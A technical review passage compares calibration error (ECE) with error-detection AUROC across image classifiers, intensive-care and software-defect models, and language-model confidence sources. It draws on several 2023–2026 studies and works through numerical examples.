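### Whether ECE rankings carry over to other datasets

People often know a network's ECE on a public benchmark but not on their own data. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examined 117,702 networks, produced by training each of 39,234 convolutional designs separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The study used Kendall's coefficient to compare the ECE rankings of 6,466 designs that differed in how their layers were connected.

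A design's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, ranks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were even negatively correlated. Ranks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet agreed somewhat better. Model width may partly explain the differences between datasets, because widening the networks had little effect on ECE for CIFAR-10 but raised it from about 3% to 8% on ImageNet. A smaller test with eleven vision transformers led to similar conclusions.

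ECE rankings also changed after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a network's ECE before and after scaling was nearly zero, so the best-calibrated network in a public collection may not be the best after a user recalibrates all the candidates. The number of bins mattered more after scaling. Rankings with 100 and 500 bins barely agreed, probably because the 500 bins averaged only about 16 test images each.

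Among networks above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy went with lower ECE, but this pattern disappeared when Tao and colleagues included less accurate ones. A study restricted to accurate networks could therefore find that low ECE goes with low AURC simply because both go with high accuracy. The benchmark can't be used to tell whether error rankings carry over between datasets any better than ECE does, because its AUROC measures how well networks detect unfamiliar or corrupted images rather than errors.

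## Medical and software-defect classifiers

The strongest evidence linking calibration to a model's performance when it can abstain comes from intensive care. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had, then removed the least certain predictions and measured performance on the rest. Performance was worse for conditions with a high ECE among the patients who had the condition, but ECE over all patients gives the opposite impression.

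### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

The data came from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records. Each of the 7,841 training cases paired a chest X-ray with measurements taken over time. The rarest condition affected 6% of cases and the most common affected 45%. One model used only the records and another used only the X-rays, while MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra combined the two in different ways.

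The researchers used entropy to decide which predictions to remove. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest at a probability of 50%. They measured performance on the remaining patients by task AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Selective AUROC and selective AUPRC summarise these results over all rejection levels. Both measure task performance, so neither is an error-detection AUROC.

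Lechuga López and colleagues also computed ECE separately for patients with the condition (positive-class ECE) and without it (negative-class ECE). In all three combined models, higher positive-class ECE correlated with lower selective AUROC and AUPRC, and each correlation was significant at the 5% level in a Spearman test. Negative-class ECE showed no clear relationship with either measure.

Those tests measured how ECE changed as predictions were removed. The Spearman coefficients below instead use ECE measured before any removal, and are calculated from MedFuse's published averages for the 25 conditions.

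| Property of the condition | Correlation with selective AUROC | Correlation with selective AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-class ECE | −0.81 | −0.92 |
| Negative-class ECE | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| ECE over all patients | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of patients with the condition | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Conditions with low ECE over all patients tended to have the worst selective results. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, MedFuse had an ECE of 0.88 points and a task AUROC of 0.856, but its selective AUROC was 0.560. Similarly, of the five models, the records-only model had both the lowest average ECE (1.42 points) and the lowest selective AUROC (0.625). The X-ray model had an ECE of 9.41 points but a slightly better selective AUROC of 0.643.

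Rarity explains part of the pattern. Controlling for the share of patients with each condition weakens the correlation between positive-class ECE and selective AUROC from −0.81 to about −0.62. Removing uncertain predictions improved AUROC for ten of the 25 conditions. All ten were among the eleven conditions with a positive-class ECE below 42 points, but they also included all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients. How common a condition was would therefore have predicted an improvement about as well as its positive-class ECE.

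### What positive-class ECE measures

When a condition is rare, patients without it dominate the overall ECE. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a model gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The model always answers "absent" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Among the 100 patients with the condition, it is always wrong with 90% confidence, so the ECE for that group alone (the positive-class ECE) is 0.90.

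A better model might give a probability of 75% to 100 patients, 75 of whom have the condition, and 2.8% to the other 900, 25 of whom have it. It is also calibrated, with an ECE of 0 apart from rounding, but its positive-class ECE is lower, at 0.43, because it identifies 75 of the 100 patients who have the condition. The error-detection AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

For the same reason, a high positive-class ECE doesn't prove a model is miscalibrated. Grouping patients by their true condition uses information the model didn't have when it made its predictions. Any calibrated model that cannot identify a rare condition will have a high positive-class ECE.

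MedFuse's results for heart attacks fit this description. About 8.6% of the training patients had had one. ECE was 0.76 points over all patients, 86.9 among those who had had a heart attack and 8.1 among the others. These figures and the Brier scores imply that MedFuse predicted "no heart attack" for almost everyone. It gave patients who had had one an average probability of about 13%, compared with 8% for the rest. The high positive-class ECE here came from confident negative predictions about patients who had had a heart attack, although Lechuga López and colleagues attribute it to overconfident positive predictions. A doctor would want to know about the missed patients even if the probabilities are calibrated.

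### Why removing uncertain cases can lower AUROC

Removing uncertain cases can lower task AUROC even when the confidence scores identify errors. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 40% probability of having a condition, 400 patients 10%, and 500 patients 2%. It predicts "absent" for all 1,000 and is wrong about the 90 who have the condition.

The 100 patients at 40% have the highest entropy, so the model abstains on them first. This removes 40 of the 90 errors and lowers the error rate from 9.0% to 5.6%. But task AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.69, because the patients who were easiest to distinguish from the rest are gone. AUPRC tends to fall too, since fewer of the remaining patients have the condition.

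In this example, the error-detection AUROC before any removal is also 0.79. When a model always predicts "absent", its errors are exactly the patients with the condition, so its task AUROC and error-detection AUROC are equal. MedFuse's error-detection AUROC for heart attacks was therefore probably close to its task AUROC of 0.713, which means its confidence separated errors from correct predictions better than chance. Its selective AUROC of 0.633 is consistent with this.

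The researchers also retrained the models with a loss that gave more weight to patients with rare conditions. The table gives MedFuse's averages over the 25 conditions.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over all patients (points) | 2.08 | 4.88 |
| Positive-class ECE (points) | 49.20 | 8.36 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.197 |
| Task AUROC | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Selective AUROC | 0.705 | 0.764 |
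| Selective AUPRC | 0.396 | 0.532 |

Overall ECE and the Brier score got worse, but positive-class ECE and both selective measures improved. Removing uncertain predictions raised AUROC for 21 of the 25 conditions, compared with ten before. Lechuga López and colleagues still call the selective gains small and inconsistent, since few were statistically significant for individual conditions.

The gains probably arise because weighted training pushes more of the probabilities for rare conditions above 50%. Removing high-entropy cases then excludes patients with probabilities near 50% and leaves confident positive and negative predictions. This would raise selective AUROC even if the model ranked patients in the same order as before, and ordinary task AUROC, which measures that ranking, barely changed. Temperature scaling moved no probabilities across 50%, and selective AUROC stayed at 0.705.

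### Error detection in medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, which also contains the simulation of two models with identical rankings, measured error detection directly. The researchers used six sets of medical images: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of the retina. They compared nine confidence scores:

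- the softmax probability of the predicted class;
- DOCTOR, which combines the probabilities of all the classes;
- Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which average over plausible versions of a network's weights;
- an ensemble of three networks;
- DUQ and TrustScore, which use distances between images in a network's internal features;
- ConfidNet, the added network that Jaeger and colleagues also tested.

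No score consistently beat the softmax probability. The result was the same with two other network designs, although those tests left out the three methods that needed separate training. Ensembles were more accurate, for example 85.3% against 83.8% on colon tissue, but were not consistently better at ranking their errors. TrustScore did badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

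The softmax probability had an error-detection AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, so it was useful but far from perfect. A threshold that accepted 80% of correct predictions also accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

The researchers conclude that better calibration doesn't necessarily improve error detection. Their evidence is indirect, because they compare only accuracy and error detection on the medical images and rely on earlier studies to show that several of these methods improve calibration. The benchmark still shows that a method's reputation for good calibration is a poor reason to expect it to find more errors.

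### Software defects

In software-defect prediction, a classifier estimates whether a file, class or function contains a bug. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 classifiers on 36 datasets and compared calibration with performance across all the combinations. One performance measure was the Matthews coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

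ECE had a Spearman correlation of −0.38 with the Matthews coefficient and −0.26 with task AUROC. Under the bell-curve assumption used for image classifiers, the better-calibrated of two random combinations would have the higher Matthews coefficient about 63% of the time and the higher task AUROC about 59% of the time. The Brier score had a stronger correlation with task AUROC, −0.58, but it doesn't measure only calibration.

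None of these correlations involves error ranking. The Matthews coefficient depends on the predicted labels, not on the confidences. Task AUROC measures how well the predicted probabilities rank buggy code above clean code. Developers should inspect code with a 95% probability of containing a bug early when they look for bugs, but late when they recheck for wrong labels. Code with a 50% probability is the best candidate for rechecking. The correlations also combine different datasets, and an easy dataset could improve both calibration and performance for every classifier.

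ECE can miss large differences between classifiers. Logistic regression and a decision tree had almost the same average ECE, 0.192 and 0.195, but their negative log-likelihoods, which penalise confident mistakes heavily, were 0.545 and 4.423. The tree's average confidence was 98%, although its Brier score suggests it was wrong about a fifth of the time. Many of its correct and wrong predictions probably had the same confidence, near 100%, which would make the errors hard to find.

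Peng and colleagues also trained classifiers on one project and tested them on another. In AEEEM, a collection of five projects, higher average confidence was correlated with a slightly better (lower) Brier score when the training and test data came from the same project (a correlation of −0.18), but with a worse score when they came from different projects (0.33). Ten of the 15 correlations between uncertainty and calibration measures changed sign between the two settings in AEEEM, but only two did in a collection of twelve NASA datasets. A relationship found on one project may therefore not hold on another.

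### When the choice of calibration measure changes the answer

The software study's ECE compares the predicted probability of a bug with how often bugs occur, while the usual ECE compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives half the files a bug probability of 0.2, and 30% of them have bugs. It gives the other half 0.8, and 90% of them have bugs. Its confidence is 0.8 on every file, and its accuracy is 70% on the first half and 90% on the second, or 80% overall. The usual ECE is therefore 0, but the software study's ECE is 0.1.

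Correcting the bug probabilities to 0.3 and 0.9 changes the confidences to 0.7 and 0.9, which raises the error-detection AUROC from 0.5 to 0.66. Calibrating by class helps here because one predicted label is less reliable than the other.

An even coarser measure compares only the average estimated risk with the overall error rate. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) used it in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* to evaluate several recalibration methods and their own new method. Each method estimates a risk for every input, but the evaluation uses only the average over the test set. The absolute difference between this average and the error rate can never exceed ECE computed without bins. Model A would score perfectly because it gives every input a 20% risk and is wrong on 20% of them. The results therefore don't show whether any of the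 methods can identify which inputs a classifier will get wrong.

For a rare condition, checking calibration separately for "present" and "absent" predictions is more useful to a doctor than positive-class ECE, because the doctor knows the prediction but not the true condition. This check can show that one answer is less reliable than its confidence suggests, but it can't show whether that answer is more likely to be wrong for some patients than for others who receive it with the same confidence. Kelly and Smyth found differences of this kind between age groups in the income data.

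## Language models

A language model writes its answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but if the question has a known answer, each response is still either right or wrong. ECE and error-detection AUROC need only that outcome and a confidence, so both apply unchanged. The identity linking a calibrated model's AUROC to the spread of its confidences also holds. The two-class ceiling on AUROC doesn't apply, because a model can give an answer and report only 10% confidence in it.

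An image classifier produces a confidence with each prediction, but for a language model, researchers have to choose how to obtain one. Their choice can affect the ranking of answers by likelihood of error much more than it affects ECE.

### Where the confidence comes from

There are four common sources:

- A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so a common score is their geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 get a score of 0.405^(1/3) = 0.74.
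- The prompt can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.
- A second model can read the answer and score how sure it sounds, based on hedging words such as "probably" and "might".
- The model can answer the same question several times, and the share of matching answers becomes the confidence. With free-text answers, someone must first group those that mean the same thing.

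Neither token probabilities nor agreement among repeated answers necessarily equals the probability that a language model's answer is right. Token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is, and a model can repeat the same mistake ten times out of ten. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that estimate the chance of an error from the model's internal activations.

### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

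Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the first three sources of confidence on 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, and took all three confidences from the same response. They report that the Kendall correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and close to zero for hedging language.

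Their results for individual models support the claim about hedging but not the general one. The Spearman coefficients below are calculated from those results, with the number of models in brackets. As before, a negative coefficient means that the two measures tend to improve together.

| Source of confidence | All models | Models above 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | −0.85 (77) | −0.52 (27) |
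| Token probabilities | −0.72 (67) | −0.63 (22) |
| Hedging language | −0.06 (77) | −0.37 (27) |

A Spearman coefficient of −0.85 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about −0.66 if the two measures are jointly normally distributed. Tao and colleagues may have described strongly negative coefficients as "low".

The strong correlation for stated numbers is less useful than it looks, because ECE here largely measures accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was right 24.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.663. The largest Qwen3 model, in reasoning mode, was right 88.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.025. If both were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was about 91% in each case, and their ECEs differed because their accuracy did. More capable models also tend to be better at ranking their errors below their correct answers, so ECE and AUROC improve together.

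Among the models with accuracy above 70%, accuracy varies less and the coefficient for stated confidence shrinks to −0.52, close to the −0.44 found among 523 image classifiers. Under the bell-curve assumption, the better-calibrated of two such models would have the higher AUROC about 68% of the time. In one exception, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a lower ECE than OpenAI's o1-mini (0.075 versus 0.218) but also a lower AUROC (0.578 versus 0.776).

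#### Malformed answers from small models

The near-zero correlation for hedging language is partly an artefact of how the judging model scored small models' responses. These responses often did not follow the required format or left out any expression of certainty, and the judging model tended to score such responses as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC even though the models had not detected their own errors. For hedging, Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than the 0.705 of the much larger Qwen3-32B, but its AUROC for stated confidence was only 0.526. Among the more accurate models, which presumably follow instructions better, the correlation for hedging is −0.37 instead of −0.06.

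Tao and colleagues also dropped every response from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. This removed about 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 responses for Qwen3-0.6B. Some reasoning models ran out of space before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, those models' published accuracy is too high.

#### Reasoning and repeated answers

When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.320 to 0.073, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, rose only from 0.712 to 0.764. Accuracy rose by 25.3 percentage points, about as much as ECE fell (24.7 points). ECE fell mostly because the model answered more questions correctly, which made its high confidence more justified.

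For the Qwen3 family, the study also measured agreement with ten further answers. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.228 | 0.689 |
| Token probabilities | 0.149 | 0.688 |
| Hedging language | 0.218 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.082 | 0.817 |

Token probabilities had a much lower ECE than stated confidence but ranked the errors no better. Agreement was best on both measures but took about ten times as much computation. Its advantage in AUROC was small or absent for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

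### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Newer commercial models show similar mismatches when the task changes. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) asked two models to estimate how likely they were to solve a problem, solve it, and then estimate how likely their answer was to be right. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

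| Model and task | ECE before answering | AUROC before | ECE after answering | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.194 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.719 | 0.315 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.679 | 0.286 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
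| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.767 | 0.472 | 0.695 |

Claude's confidence before answering was far better calibrated on trivia than on logic puzzles, but it separated right from wrong answers better on the puzzles. GPT-5.4 had both its lowest ECE and its lowest AUROC on trivia. Someone who used ECE to decide where to rely on these confidences would choose trivia, where they are among the least helpful for finding errors.

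On the same logic puzzle answers, GPT-5.4's ECE fell by 0.197 once the model had seen its own solution, but its AUROC rose by only 0.011, well within the margin of error of about 0.05. On mathematics, by contrast, Claude's confidence went from useless to fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, while its ECE fell modestly.

### Similar ECE, different resolution

Comparing several confidence sources on the same questions gives a cleaner test, because accuracy and difficulty are then the same for all of them. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, did this with five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. They recalibrated three signals:

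- stated confidence, chosen from five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea";
- a probe that reads the model's activations before it answers, and was trained to predict whether repeated answers would disagree;
- agreement between ten answers.

Over all available test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The difference between the best and worst was well within sampling error. Each signal was available for a different set of questions, so the next table covers only the 842 questions that had all three. Resolution, from the Brier decomposition, measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels.

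| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the signals by ECE gives the reverse of their order by resolution. Stated confidence was the best calibrated but had half as much resolution as agreement did. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and recalibrated stated confidence mostly stayed near the success rate for each model and task. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 50%.

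Within a single task, agreement probably has more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ratio of two includes resolution that any signal gains by having higher confidence on easier tasks, because each combination was recalibrated separately. That gain is roughly equal for all three signals, so it makes the ratio smaller.

Stated confidence also changed with how the researchers asked for it. The Spearman correlation between confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 and confidence given as one of the five labels was only 0.13. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but in 27% of those it chose to pass when a right answer would gain one point and a wrong answer would lose two. These are small, older models, so larger ones may be more consistent.

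### A probe that predicts the base rate

The sharpest contrast between ECE and AUROC comes from probes for one kind of error. When asked who holds an office, a language model sometimes names the previous holder, even though it favours the current one if the question mentions the date. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open models to recognise questions that would trigger this error. They recalibrated the probes with isotonic regression and tested them on 1,337 questions about countries, companies and other organisations that were absent from the training data.

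Every probe had an ECE below 0.02. The AUROC here measures how well the scores separate questions that trigger the error from the rest.

| Model | Questions that trigger the error | AUROC | Questions flagged | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32 (2.4%) | 0.467 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 (2.9%) | 0.571 | 38 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 (5.3%) | 0.657 | 146 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 (6.5%) | 0.598 | 85 | 13 |

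The probes flagged a question when they gave it at least about a 15% chance of triggering the error. Even the best probe missed more than three quarters of the questions that triggered it. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low ECE to the rarity of the error, since a probe can be well calibrated by giving every question the average risk, as Model A does. The Brier scores fit this explanation. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probe scored 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.023 that a constant prediction of 2.4% would score. None of the four probes beat such a constant prediction.

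An earlier version of the test gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69. In that version, questions about the same organisation could appear in both the training and test data, so the probes could partly rely on recognising the organisation.

### Long reasoning traces

Models that reason at length produce far more text that can be used to judge an answer. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on 10,000 questions about medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning, then tested them on six other datasets. Some estimators used the text of the trace, and others used the model's activations or token probabilities at successive stages.

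| Estimator | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Probe applied to one stage at a time | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| Network that links successive stages | 0.150 | 0.653 |
| Text reader | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| Text reader that also models the stages | 0.148 | 0.670 |

In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' main comparison of ten methods, the better-calibrated methods generally ranked errors better, with a Spearman correlation of −0.79 between ECE and AUROC. Khanmohammadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that calibration and error ranking persistently trade off, because one method had the best ECE and another had the best AUROC. But the method with the best ECE had an AUROC only 0.002 below the highest, while results for a single method typically varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between models.

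That correlation doesn't show what happens when someone optimises calibration alone, because the researchers chose each method's settings by a score that rewarded both calibration and AUROC. They did this after finding that tuning for AUROC alone often gave very poor calibration. The more consistent problem was that every method ranked errors badly on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers left out agreement between answers because it would have required generating many long traces for each question.

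### What poor ranking costs

A model that abstains on low-confidence questions withholds some correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated this for a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. The model's confidences followed a published calibration curve for a language model and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

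Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, then abstains until only 5% of its remaining answers are wrong. It would keep 360 correct answers and about 19 wrong ones, and decline the other 621 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its correct answers and keep 540. The loss of correct answers fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

These losses depend on the distribution of confidences as well as on AUROC. Consider two perfectly calibrated models that are both right 75% of the time:

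- One gives 95% confidence to 39.4% of its answers and 62% to the rest. It can meet the 5% limit by giving only the first group, which contains half its correct answers.
- The other gives 93% confidence to 43.75% of its answers and 61% to the rest. Even its more confident group contains 7% errors, so it can't meet the limit without declining every question.

Both have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full curve showing how many correct answers are kept at each error rate, instead of relying on ECE or AUROC.

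#### Sending doubtful answers to people

Passing low-confidence questions to a person depends on the same ranking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, science, long documents and deception. They recalibrated the model's stated confidence and chose thresholds for passing questions to a person. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

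Poor ranking was only part of the problem, because the recruits were also right on just 49.9% of the questions. They were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9%, but perfect routing could still have gained almost nine points instead of 0.4. On the three datasets about detecting deception, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.50, so none helped identify which of the model's judgements needed checking.

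### Is the limit fundamental?

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROCs for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. Agreement-based confidence averaged 0.79 across 30 model-task combinations. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate all their true answers from their false ones.

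Yona and colleagues cite evidence that probes for truthfulness often fail on new kinds of question, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. They also cite training that taught models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to report their own false statements. But these results could reflect weak methods. Other researchers think models do represent which answers are true, and that better probes could extract this information. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it holds for the many obscure facts a model might be asked about.

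Later results exceed the range in their review. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between answers for three open models at several points in training. They used two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Jeopardy.

| Model | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| Marin 8B | 0.897 | 0.886 |
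| Olmo 3 32B | 0.903 | 0.893 |

So 0.85 isn't a general ceiling. But the conjecture concerns obscure facts, while these questions are mostly about better-known ones, and much of the AUROC comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. AUROC on TriviaQA was still 0.83 to 0.85 when the researchers reused confidences that an earlier version of the model had given to its own answers, without access to the answers under test.

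To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues looked only at questions that one version of a model answered correctly and another answered wrongly, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. On these questions, the AUROC for agreement fell to between 0.73 and 0.82. Agreement therefore still helped predict whether a particular version would answer correctly, but less than the overall figures suggest.

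Training on labelled answers helped little on the full datasets. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models to report their confidence, using right and wrong answers from the same versions they later tested. The highest AUROC was 0.901, no better than agreement alone. On the questions where two versions differed, the same training raised AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.86, so agreement alone did not capture all the usable information. Most of the gain disappeared on biomedical questions.

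These results are consistent with a limit but can't establish one, because a better method might find information that these methods missed. AUROC also remains below 0.95, the level at which abstaining would withhold few correct answers in the simulation. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should answer anyway and hedge according to how consistently they would repeat the answer. Users would then still get the correct answers, but they would get no warning about a mistake that the model repeats every time.
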